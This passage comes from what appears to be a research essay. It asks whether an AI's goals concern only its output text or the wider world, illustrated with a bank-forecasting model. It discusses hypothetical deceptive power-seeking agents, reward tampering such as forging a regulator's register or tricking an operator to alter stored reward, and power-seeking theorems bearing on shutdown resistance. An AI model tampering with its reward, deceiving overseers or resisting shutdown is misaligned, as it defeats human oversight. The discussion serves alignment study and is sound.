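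They also argue that a world has no inputs or outputs, but a model for choosing actions needs both. It must either take in a possible action and predict what the agent will observe, or produce actions and observations together so that the agent can check what tends to accompany each action. The laws of physics do not determine where on Earth the input belongs, so a system has to add a rule, such as "my action is whatever these memory cells contain". This rule makes the model longer, however good the rest of it is.

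This shows that Model M adds some complexity, but not that it adds much. If a system already has concepts for chips, programs and language models, the rule might be quite short. A developer could supply most of it by writing at the top of the context that the reader of this text is a language model and that depositors see its answers. The system would still have to connect that sentence with its own choices, but it would not have to derive the idea itself.

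### Agents inside their environment

Many researchers distrust models that separate an agent neatly from its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller and observes it only on the screen, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best input. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is part of that environment, and she is too small to hold a detailed model of all of it.

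Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which exchanges actions and observations with the world but is not part of it. Real agents are more like Emmy, and may not have well-defined input and output channels. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) draws the same contrast and adds that an agent that takes into account that its environment can damage it will protect itself in ways nobody intended.

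Being part of the world also makes it hard for a system to compare actions. A standard method is to calculate the probability of an outcome given an action, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. Suppose the bank's model predicts its own output so well that it assigns probability one to publishing "sound". It then assigns probability zero to publishing "at risk", so the probability that the bank fails given "at risk" is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

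Demski and Garrabrant show that using logic instead of probability can also go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for proofs of what each choice would bring, and takes the ten unless it can prove that the five brings more. If the agent proved the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five. The sentence would then be true, since in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

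Cohen and Hutter anticipate objections of this kind. They insist that an agent needs a world-model with inputs and outputs in order to act with it, and that this is not a "mistaken, dualistic, philosophical hang-up". I think the two positions are compatible. Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody knows how to define the comparison between alternatives when the agent is part of what it is modelling, but they do not suggest that an agent could choose without making one. The difficulties they describe even support Cohen and Hutter's claim that a description of what actually happens does not tell an agent what would have happened otherwise.

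However, *Embedded Agency* also suggests that there may be more than one reasonable place to put the input. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, one of them might think of its decision as controlling only its own body or both bodies. So the objector cannot infer where a system's modelled boundary lies from the fact that its outputs are physical, and a defender of the distinction cannot infer it from an engineer's diagram with one arrow going in and another coming out.

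### A predictor with no concept of itself

If a system needs an extra rule to connect its actions with a place on Earth, it might model much of the world, and even itself, without that rule. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that machine learning systems normally work this way. He was responding to Demski's story about a machine that learns to predict anything. Such a machine might learn that the world contains a device that makes accurate predictions, but treat it like anything else. Maxwell thought the machine would need special code, which he called an "ego", to recognise the device as itself.

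Maxwell compared this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column might make investors sell, which would make the prediction wrong, and looks instead for a prediction that would still hold once published. Maxwell argued that this check is an additional step, which a system that simply predicts does not take.

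Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a predictor that had to model itself would store the same information twice, once in the machinery it predicts with and once in its model of the device. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and Hubinger thought this would amount to an ego. Maxwell replied that someone who sees a stapler may assume it works like other staplers without thinking they are all the same object. Similarly, a predictor could use the same machinery to predict the device without recognising the device as itself.

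Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the machine would probably stay dualist if its training was consequence-blind, but not if developers scored its predictions about the real future. Maxwell answered that the second case sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he had in mind.

But a predictor can take account of its own influence without knowing that the influence is its own. A commenter, Bunthut, imagined a predictor that has learned that "the metal box on your desk" always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The predictor is that box, but does not know it. When someone asks a question whose answer depends on what the box will tell them, the predictor works out what the box would say and gives that as its answer.

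In the newspaper example, an AI forecasts bank runs, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be correct once published. Suppose the AI believes the paper always prints the lowest forecast that will prove correct. When the editor asks about a run, the AI reasons that the paper will print 10 percent and that depositors' reactions will make the probability of a run 10 percent, so it answers 10 percent. The paper prints this answer, so the belief was right. If the AI had believed the paper always prints the highest such forecast, it would have answered 90 percent, and that belief would also have been right.

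So a predictor with no concept of itself can learn that some process in the world matches its outputs. The newspaper's AI models the forecast in the paper as affecting depositors, but it does not model its own output as affecting them, although the two are the same string. This makes the modelled boundary ambiguous, because whether it includes the depositors depends on whether we describe the string as the paper's forecast or as the AI's output.

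### When outputs have visible results

Cohen and Hutter's argument begins with the claim that actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation. This fits pretraining fairly well, because the training text is fixed. A system may still benefit from situational awareness, an understanding of how it fits into the world. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think this is only minimally useful for pretraining, but they list several ways it could help. A model might predict its training data better if it understood how developers select that data. It might also predict what other AI systems write by examining its own workings, or recognise its own earlier outputs in the data.

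They expect this understanding to develop eventually, once it becomes the most efficient way to improve predictions further. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the online version, questioned whether the benefit was as small as they claimed. He argued that developers clean their data more and more strictly, and a model that knows this can predict the data better. Hubinger replied that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than in settings where a model acts directly in the world.

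Tool use is one of these settings. Suppose a model outputs a command to list the files in a folder. A program runs the command and adds the result to the model's context. If the model then deletes one of the files, the next list is shorter. This may happen many times during reinforcement learning. A theory in which outputs affect nothing beyond the computation cannot explain why the list changed. If a theory that includes the effects of commands gives each result a probability of 0.9, and one that leaves them out gives it 0.5, each result favours the first theory by a factor of 1.8. After 24 results, this outweighs initial odds of a million to one in favour of the second.

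This limits how far we can extend Cohen and Hutter's conclusion to current systems, many of which use tools. It does not refute their claim, which is only about imitation learners.

In one version of the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a language model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach a marked square. It reached the square in all 100 runs, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could also decode plans several steps long and a rough map that included the positions of the model and the marked square. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so its choices seem to depend on a representation of something its outputs change.

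That is evidence of a boundary wider than the string, but not that the model recognises itself. Its "position" is a symbol on a map, and it could learn that its answers move this symbol without representing that it is a language model or where it is running. Self-recognition would not show that the model treats its output as part of the world either, because a model that could reliably pick out its own sentences might still not represent the fact that depositors read them.

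*General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, adds theoretical support to the experiment. It proves that any agent able to generalise to tasks with multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that we can extract this model from the agent's policy. An agent that handles many different tasks with tools will therefore need a model that covers what its tools affect. But the agent's environment might be a single isolated computer. A system that has only ever edited files there may model its commands as changing only files, which would place it somewhere between Model N and Model M.

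### What a system tracks and what it does with it

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a way to separate a system's knowledge of the world from what it does with that knowledge. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. They use "camera" to mean any operation that turns the state of the world into data. For a language model, the camera is the whole process in which events lead people to write things on the internet, and developers then collect the text, filter it and split it into tokens.

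Predicting what a camera will show is different from predicting the world. In an example from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place, so the same predicted image is compatible with a theft and with a safe diamond. But a good predictor needs a model of the world, because almost anything in it could affect what the camera shows.

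To compare different kinds of system, Hubinger and colleagues ask which camera each one tracks, and how it gets from what it expects the camera to show to an output. They consider five:

| System | What it tracks | How it chooses its output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimising its training loss | which text would be in the training set, supposing it is in training | picks the output with the lowest expected loss |
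| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | future prompts and their correct continuations | picks an overall policy, and may accept errors now to make later predictions easier |
| Deceptive agent seeking power | whatever its objective measures, such as the number of paperclips | picks the output that makes this come out best |
| General inductor | many hypotheses about where its data come from | predicts what comes next, weighting each hypothesis by its probability |
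| Predictor with a fixed physical camera | a particular source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | gives the most likely next observation |

The comparison leaves out the world-model, on the assumption that it is effectively the same in all five cases. This is a problem for the modelled boundary, because the same boundary is then compatible with completely different ways of choosing outputs. The deceptive agent in the third row must understand that its outputs affect the world, because it chooses them for their effects. The predictor in the last row could understand this equally well but, like the self-consistent forecaster, use that understanding only to work out what to predict.

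An agent that minimises training loss further complicates the first row, because it imagines that it is in training even after deployment. When a depositor asks whether the bank is safe, such an agent might know that a worried person will read the answer and still choose the text that would have scored best if the conversation had been in its training set. Its goal then concerns a training record that does not exist, although it has no false beliefs about the depositor.

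Hubinger and colleagues cannot tell from theory which of these structures real models have. They are very uncertain about how a model gets from its understanding of the world to its predictions, and expect that only research into models' internal workings will settle this.

### A room with one door

Designers could try to build a boundary and make sure the system learns about it, instead of relying on what the system happens to believe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a learning agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with typed text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0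 for every remaining step.

The agent optimizes only for its reward in the current episode. Its text can't affect anything outside the room until the episode's last reward is fixed, so it has no incentive to control the outside world. Any power it might seek would be inside the room.

However, this is a fact about the room, and the agent acts on its beliefs about the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that these beliefs might be wrong. The operator's reward has always matched the number stored in the computer's memory, so the agent cannot tell from experience which of the two it is maximising. If it is maximising the stored number, it might gain by tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that later alters the memory. They conclude that even if a causal diagram has good properties, we cannot immediately conclude that an agent in that situation will behave well.

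Their solution is to make the agent favour models in which the outside world is effectively frozen during an episode. Each model has a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, for working out what happens between the agent's actions and its rewards. The agent gives the model an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells gets about a thousandth of the weight. A model can calculate changes to the outside world after the episode, when memory is unlimited, so calculating them during the episode wastes cells.

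They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to some real feature of the world that does not depend on outside events influenced by the agent's actions in that episode. Their key assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards. The agent is theoretical and would take far too much computation to build. The evidence for the memory assumption is modest and comes from a public leaderboard, where, among the better-performing agents, those in larger environments used more memory.

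The design shows that a strict boundary can enclose more than text. The operator is inside the room, and the agent's reward depends on what the operator thinks of its answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only insofar as the operator can tell the difference. By the definitions used so far, its goal is world-directed, but it concerns only the part of the world inside the room.

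### The number on the box

The confusion between the operator's reward and the stored number is one case of a more general problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observations, and find that such an agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

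The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which tries to maximise it. The agent's reward could be the number on the box (the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model), and all past rewards fit both. A sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to test which model is right, and if the risk were small, it could do so by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the paper, which would refute the distal model, and from then on the agent would try to control what the camera sees.

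No experiment could give the opposite result, because whatever reward arrives is by definition the one that arrived. The agent may therefore conclude that sending the reward itself pleased its designers.

Suppose developers reward the bank's AI system each evening if the regulator's register lists the bank as open. Reward depends on the bank itself under the distal model and on the register under the proximal model. We asked earlier whether a forged entry would satisfy a system that claims to want to save the bank. A system with the right tools could run this test itself by forging an entry, and it would learn that forged entries are rewarded.

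A target that is closer to the system is therefore not necessarily safer. An agent that wants its camera to go on showing a 1 can always use more energy to protect the camera, and may compete with people for that energy. Under either reward model, an agent may believe that its actions can affect the box, the camera and everything around them. The models differ in which of these things counts towards reward, and the modelled boundary does not capture that difference.

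### A system that discovers its readers

We can test the modelled boundary directly by keeping a system's goal fixed and changing only what it believes about its readers. Suppose a system publishes the daily line about the bank but thinks that nobody sees it. It believes the bank has a 40 percent chance of surviving, whatever it writes. Then it learns that depositors read the line, and that the bank has a 90 percent chance of surviving after "sound" and a 40 percent chance after "at risk". What it publishes depends on its target:

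| Target | Before it learns of its readers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the line reads "sound" | "sound" | "sound" |
| the bank survives | either word | "sound" |
| the line is correct | "at risk" (correct 60 percent of the time) | "sound" (correct 90 percent of the time) |

All three systems start with the same boundary and end with the same wider one. Only the first row stays the same. The second system starts to publish "sound" consistently, and the third switches from one word to the other. But their targets have not changed. The second system wanted the bank to survive all along, but previously thought it could do nothing to help. Its boundary described what it believed it could do to reach its target, and that belief changed.

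A football fan watching a match on television is in a similar position. She wants her team to win and knows that shouting at the screen will not help, but her wish is still about the match. In the stadium, where the players could hear her, she might shout for the same reason, with some hope of success. Similarly, a subagent with Model N could have a bank's survival as its goal. Its model of Earth may include the bank and lack only a connection from its own actions to what happens to the bank. Such a system would be harmless as long as that connection was missing, but it would be wrong to call its goal text-directed.

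The objector might reply that the discovery could have changed the system's goal as well as its beliefs. To check, we can tell the system that the website has closed and that its lines now go to an archive nobody will open. If it believes this, and its goal has always been the bank's survival, it should again have no preference between the two words. If it still prefers "sound", it may have acquired a new goal about the line itself. This test only works if the system learns the news from its context. If developers retrain it on the evening's results, they may change its goal and its beliefs together, and we couldn't tell which change affected its preference.

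The modelled boundary does limit which goals a system can have, because a system with no representation of banks cannot aim at a bank's survival. It also helps predict what a system will do today. But a developer who relies on it for safety is relying on the system not knowing that depositors read its lines, and the system could learn this from a single sentence in its context.

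## Which differences between world histories the goal counts

The three systems that discovered they had readers held the same beliefs but counted different things as success. So we might sort goals by which differences between possible courses of events matter for success, regardless of what the system believes it can affect.

### The string as a function of the world

A world history, written w, is a complete course of events, including every withdrawal and every inscription of every string. A utility function u assigns a number to each world history, such as 1 if the history fulfills the goal and 0 if it does not.

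Each world history determines which string the system emits. Let π be the function that maps each history to that string. If w is a day on which the model publishes "sound", the depositors stay calm and it rains in the afternoon, then π(w) = "sound". Mathematicians call a function like this a projection because it keeps one aspect of its input and discards the rest.

Now take any utility v over strings, such as one that gives 1 to "sound" and 0 to "at risk". It immediately provides a utility over world histories:

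u(w) = v(π(w))

This is the objection as a formula. It works for every possible v, so every goal about strings is also a goal about world histories. The defender has already accepted this conclusion.

But the formula also allows an exact definition of the goals it produces. A goal is text-directed if, for all world histories w and w′,

whenever π(w) = π(w′), u(w) = u(w′).

A goal is text-directed when any two histories with the same string have the same utility, however much they differ otherwise. Any utility of the form v(π(w)) meets this condition. Conversely, if u meets it, we can let v(s) be the utility that all histories with string s share, and then u(w) = v(π(w)). So the text-directed goals are exactly those that the objector's formula produces.

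Uncertainty about the world does not change the expected utility of choosing a string. If the system's choice fixes the string s, its expected utility is the sum of P(w | s) · v(π(w)) over all histories w. Every history with a probability above zero contains the string s, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is v(s). The depositors' behaviour affects how probable each history is, but not the expected utility.

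The definition is exact only once we decide which physical event counts as emitting the string. Suppose an employee changes "sound" to "at risk" after the model has finished but before the line appears online. The string is "sound" if π takes it from the model's output in the computer's memory, and "at risk" if π takes it from the website. A goal that the website display "sound" is therefore text-directed if π uses the website but not if π uses the memory, because two histories with the same contents in memory can have different websites.

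### Six goals for one bank

With two possible lines and two possible fates for the bank, there are four kinds of world history. Suppose a goal counts exactly two of them as success. There are six such goals:

| Target | "sound", survives | "sound", fails | "at risk", survives | "at risk", fails | Utility depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the line reads "sound" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | the string |
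| the line reads "at risk" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | the string |
| the bank survives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the bank |
| the bank fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the bank |
| the line is correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both together |
| the line is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | both together |

We test whether a goal is text-directed by comparing its numbers in the two "sound" columns, and then in the two "at risk" columns. The goals about the line pass, because their numbers are equal within each pair. The goal that the bank survives has a 1 in one "sound" column and a 0 in the other, so it fails.

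The accuracy goal also gives 1 and 0 to those two histories, so it is not text-directed. It does not depend on the bank alone either, because it gives 1 to one history in which the bank survives and 0 to the other.

Text-directed goals are a small minority of all goals over world histories. If a goal can count any set of the four histories as success, including none or all of them, there are 2⁴ = 16 goals. Only four are text-directed: the two about the line, the one that is always fulfilled, and the one that never is. If the day could go 100 ways after each line instead of two, there would be 2²⁰⁰ goals, but still only four text-directed ones. A claim that holds for most goals over world histories may therefore fail for all the text-directed ones.

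### Any behaviour maximises some utility

The formula writes goals about text in the form decision theorists use for goals in general. An objector may hope to draw a substantial conclusion from this, because there are well-known arguments that capable agents maximise expected utility.

Coherence arguments try to show that any agent whose choices do not fit some utility function is following a strategy that another strategy would beat. Suppose somebody would pay a cent to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea. A trader can take three cents from them and leave them with the tea they started with. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes how people argue from this to a warning about AI. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent values and maximising the expected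 sum. Highly intelligent systems that pursue goals would probably be better than people at achieving them, so it would be dangerous if their goals did not match ours.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah identifies a gap in this reasoning. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if the policy would take action a after the history so far, h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and any other behaviour gets less, so the agent maximises this utility.

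The construction needs a small change if an agent's behaviour affects how long it keeps running. Suppose a policy shuts the agent down after three steps. The agent then gets a total utility of 3, but it might get more by disobeying the policy at the third step and obeying it for a hundred steps afterwards. We can prevent this by giving no further utility once the agent has departed from the policy. More simply, we can assign a whole world history a utility of 1 if the agent follows the policy throughout, and 0 otherwise.

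AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. A bank model that publishes "sound" on Mondays and "at risk" on other days also maximises a utility function over world histories, as would a model with a broken random number generator. We can write down such a function only when we already know everything the system would do, so it cannot help us predict anything.

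We normally attribute goals differently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The goal that the bank survives passes this test if we can use it to predict what a system will do when depositors change how they react. Shah's utility function fails this test because we would have to look up the system's response before adding it to the function.

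Critics dispute Shah's conclusion, but mostly not his construction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Other critics point out that reinforcement learning usually scores later outcomes, so a system that goes round in circles and achieves nothing will score badly, even if some peculiar utility function ranks circles highest. This is a good reason to expect some trained systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on what developers reward and does not follow from the fact that the system's behaviour fits a utility function over world histories.

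The claim that an agent maximises utility becomes informative once we limit what the utility can depend on. In *a simple toy coherence theorem*, only the state of the world at one final time has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so learning that a policy is optimal is informative only when the values differ.

The bank example shows what such a restriction rules out. Suppose a model can always save or ruin the bank by its choice of line, and it saves the bank when the managers are in the office and ruins it when they are away. If value depends only on whether the bank is open that evening, both choices can be optimal only if survival and failure are worth the same. If one is worth more, the model should always bring it about, wherever the managers are. A utility over whole histories can make both choices optimal without this equality, because it can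 also depend on where the managers were.

So we learn nothing about a system from the objector's formula alone, because a goal about one word, a goal about the bank's survival and a fit of twitching can all be written as utilities over world histories.

### Four pixels and fifty steps

A stronger version of the objection would be that goals over world histories usually favour gaining or keeping control. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved related theorems about Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions. They showed that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Power here roughly means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and keeping options open is one way to have it.

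Alexander Turner, the lead researcher, later compared three kinds of utility in a simple environment. An agent sees a black-and-white image through a webcam. In the smallest version, the image has four pixels. At each of 50 steps, the agent chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and its later choices don't affect the image. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it can keep changing the image until the end.

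Suppose first that utility depends on the whole sequence of images. After pixel 1, only one sequence is possible. After pixel 2, the agent has 49 choices left with four options each, so 4⁴⁹ sequences are possible, or about 3 × 10²⁹. If we randomly shuffle any utility function's values among all these sequences, the highest value is equally likely to land on each one. It therefore lands on the sequence that follows death in only one of every 4⁴⁹ + 1 shuffles. (If several sequences share the highest value, death may tie for best more often, but it can't be strictly best.) In all other shuffles, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good. The preference is already noticeable in shorter episodes, where four out of five shuffles favour pixel 2 with two steps, and 16 out of 17 do with three.

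Utility could also depend on the agent's own actions. A dead agent cannot change the image, but Turner's model still lets it choose a pixel at each step, and the history includes those choices. There are then 4⁴⁹ histories after pixel 1 and 4⁴⁹ after pixel 2, so the highest utility is equally likely to fall in either group. For every shuffle that favours survival, another favours death. Turner concludes that an agent with a randomly chosen utility of this kind would appear to twitch at random.

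The remaining kind of utility comes from rewards for individual states, as in most reinforcement learning. Turner lets the last image continue for ever and has the agent maximise its average reward, so only the last image matters. There is one possible last image after death, and he counts 16 after pixel 2, one for each pattern of four black or white pixels, so the agent prefers pixel 2 in at least 16 out of 17 shuffles. The count of 16 seems too high, because an agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step alternates between an even and an odd number of black pixels. Only eight patterns can then come last, which makes the fraction eight out of nine. With either count, the tendency to prefer pixel 2 is much weaker than for whole sequences of images.

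| Utility depends on | Cases after pixel 1 | Cases after pixel 2 | Shuffles that favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | all but about one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| the last image | 1 | 16 by Turner's count, or 8 | 16/17, or 8/9 |
| all actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | half |

The last row is closely related to goals about text. The environment is deterministic, so the agent's 50 choices determine every image. A utility over actions and images is therefore a utility over sequences of 50 choices among four options or, if we call the options tokens, over output strings of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of four. This utility may rank those strings in any order, and across all the orders there is no general preference for keeping control of the image.

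Chess programs show the same effect in a less artificial setting. Programmers made a chess engine assign random numbers to positions and play against itself at different search depths, and the deeper search consistently won. It tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more freedom, because a branch that leads to more positions has more chances to contain an extreme number. An engine that looks only one move ahead has no such tendency, because it effectively assigns a random number to its own next move. The comparison is loose, since chess has an opponent, but here too it matters whether the numbers are assigned to the player's actions or to what may follow from them.

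Making a goal depend on less can strengthen, weaken or remove the tendency to seek control. In Turner's environment, ignoring the agent's actions creates a tendency to keep control, and then ignoring all images except the last weakens it. He also describes a small world where the agent goes either left, where it can reach a triangle, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. There are two final states on the left and three on the right, and his original theorem guarantees that at least half of all shuffles favour going right. If reward depends only on the shapes, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right. But if reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, shuffling the two values favours being alive and being dead equally often. The projection π ignores everything except the string, and we have to work out the effect of that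 separately.

### Putting the action into the observation

Turner remarks that we can rewrite any utility over actions and observations as a utility over observations alone. We only have to include the agent's previous action in its next observation. In the pixel example, we might add a caption under the image with the pixel the agent last chose.

This is a formal version of the objection about strings. The agent can see its own output, so a goal about the output is a goal about what the agent sees. Nearly all goals about what the agent sees favour keeping control, so it seems that nearly all goals about outputs must too.

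The mistake is to apply a result about the camera without captions to the camera with captions. Without captions, all histories after the agent's death look the same, so they count as one. With captions, the image freezes when the agent dies, but the caption keeps changing because the agent still chooses a pixel at each step. The captioned camera can therefore show 4⁴⁹ different sequences after pixel 1, as many as after pixel 2. If we shuffle values among these sequences, half of the shuffles favour pixel 2. The rewriting matches each old history with one new history, so it cannot change how many histories each choice leaves open.

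An objector might try again with a richer world, in which many things happen besides the agent's actions and most utilities over histories favour control. It would not follow that most text-directed utilities favour control, even though they are among the utilities counted. The bank table shows why. If we start with the goal that the line reads "sound" and shuffle its two 1s and two 0s among the four histories, we get each of the six possible goals equally often. Four of the six are not text-directed, so shuffling utilities among world histories mostly turns goals about text into goals about something else.

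To find what text-directed goals have in common, we have to shuffle the values of strings, v, rather than those of histories, u. With two strings, the only resulting goals are that the line reads "sound" and that it reads "at risk". Neither gives the system any reason to care what happens to the bank.

Applying Turner's comparison to real systems raises a more serious problem. His dead agent goes on choosing pixels, but a switched-off computer emits no tokens. Suppose an operator can stop a model after the first of 50 tokens. Stopping it leaves only one possible string, the single token, whereas leaving it on allows 4⁴⁹ longer ones. As in the earlier comparison, nearly every ranking of these strings favours staying on.

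So the balance between survival and death in the pixel example requires that no event in the world limits which strings the system can emit. For a goal about a single line, this holds only once the system has emitted the line. When a goal covers many outputs or a long period, events can interfere for longer.

### What the counts leave out

Turner himself is now one of the strongest critics of applying these results to AI systems. In a May 2023 note, he stood by the narrow technical claims but called them practically irrelevant to alignment. Applying them to AI systems treats reward functions as goals and policies as optimal. Real policies are not optimal, and he thinks reward usually serves to update a network's parameters during training.

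The assumption of optimality is the easier one to relax. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a decision procedure can tend to seek power without being optimal. It is enough for the procedure to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect what it chooses. They examined procedures ranging from optimal choice to choices informed by learning, and found that many are retargetable. But this result still applies to most settings of the parameter, and developers do not choose settings at random.

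Thorstad (2024) focuses on this gap in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asking what it means for an agent that "most" shuffled rewards favour some action. The agent acts on its own rewards, or its own uncertainty about them, and has no reason to worry about how someone else might have rearranged them. The claim about "most" rewards matters only if designers or environments could easily have produced the rearranged rewards instead, and this needs an argument.

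He illustrates the point with an agent who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the true moral values of these four actions would make one of the harmful ones best. This is no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation to harm her.

Counting also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although training may produce simple goals much more often than complicated ones. Turner thinks that weighting goals by simplicity would change the numbers for utilities over actions and observations but not the overall conclusion, because for any action there is a fairly simple utility that favours it, such as "1 if the agent takes this action at this step, and otherwise 0". The effect on rewards over states is less clear. Describing the rearrangement that turns a goal that disfavours power into one that favours it may take a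 lot of information, so the new goal may be much less likely to arise than the old one.

Another of Thorstad's objections is directly relevant to the trick with captions. In many of these models, being shut down is a single state that the agent can never leave, which is why so few rearrangements favour it. Thorstad replaces this state with Dreamland, a large network of states that agents can enter but never leave. Inside, they do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there.

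Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If agents would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then we cannot predict what agents will do by counting states, and the argument that they would resist shutdown loses its support. The second possibility seems right. An agent that wants the bank to survive gains nothing from a choice between ten thousand ways of counting sheep. Dreamland adds differences between states just as captions add differences between images, and an agent has reason to keep these options open only if its goal depends on those differences.

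Power in these theorems also differs somewhat from power in everyday life. Tarsney counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as clear ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. Turner expects money and social influence to fit into his framework eventually, but acknowledges that the theorems do not directly show that agents would seek them. Thorstad adds that the theorems are fully compatible with an agent seeking power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as the best outcome. Even someone who accepts the mathematics therefore needs further premises to get from flipped pixels to a system that takes over a bank.

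### A conclusion that needs no counting

These criticisms seriously weaken any forecast that AI systems will probably seek power because most utility functions favour it. They do not affect a simpler conclusion about text-directed goals, which we can prove without shuffling anything.

Suppose a system can follow either of two plans, and each possible string has the same probability under both. Under one plan, the system also gains control of the bank's computers. For a text-directed goal, a plan's expected utility is the sum of P(s) · v(s) over all strings s. Because the probabilities are the same, the sum is the same for both plans whatever v is, so no text-directed goal gives the system a reason to prefer the plan that brings control.

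This holds for every text-directed goal, so it does not matter which of these goals training tends to produce or how simple they are. Adding Dreamland to the environment also makes no difference, as long as the probabilities of the strings stay the same.

Suppose the line reads "sound" under both plans and the bank would ordinarily have a 90 percent chance of surviving. A system that controls the bank's computers could block withdrawals and perhaps raise this chance to 99 percent. The strings are equally probable under both plans, but a system whose goal is the bank's survival prefers the plan that gives it control. The objector's formula obscures this difference between goals about the text and goals about the bank, because it describes both as utilities over world histories.

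The result depends on the strings being equally probable. If controlling the computers makes "sound" even slightly more likely to appear, a system whose goal is to make it appear has some reason to prefer control. Even if the probabilities are equal, a system that is indifferent between the two plans might still follow the harmful one.

A ranking of strings can also contain a lot of information about the world. Suppose developers estimate that the bank has a 90 percent chance of surviving if the system publishes "sound" and a 40 percent chance if it publishes "at risk", and they fix v("sound") = 0.9 and v("at risk") = 0.4. The resulting goal is text-directed by definition, since its utility depends only on the line. On an ordinary morning, a system with this goal publishes the same line as a system whose goal is the bank's survival, and for the time being it is just as useful.

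But it would still publish "sound" after depositors had started reading the word as a warning, because nobody has updated the two numbers. It would also gain nothing by blocking withdrawals, since that changes the bank's chances without changing the line. Developers who want advice about the bank from a system with no stake in it might accept this tradeoff, provided they keep the numbers up to date. If the numbers are wrong, or if someone chose them to cause a run, the system will publish the line that ruins the bank, and its goal will still be text-directed.

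## How many outputs, times and places the goal covers

The text-directed goals discussed so far have mostly been about one line on one morning. But a target made only of text can cover much more, such as everything the model will ever publish. The range of a goal is the outputs, times and places over which its target has to hold. With a wider range, more events can spoil the target, so a system has more reason to interfere with them.

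### From one line to all text

Here are five goals for the bank's model, from the narrowest range to the widest:

| Target | When the outcome is settled | What can affect it besides the model's choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| this morning's line reads "sound" | when the line appears | the machinery that emits it |
| the website's log still contains "sound" tomorrow | tomorrow | disks, and anyone who can edit the log |
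| nobody writes "at risk" in a conversation between the model and a depositor | when the conversation ends | the depositor |
| every line the model ever publishes reads "sound" | when it publishes for the last time | anyone who can retrain the model |
| no text anywhere reads "at risk" | never | everyone who writes |

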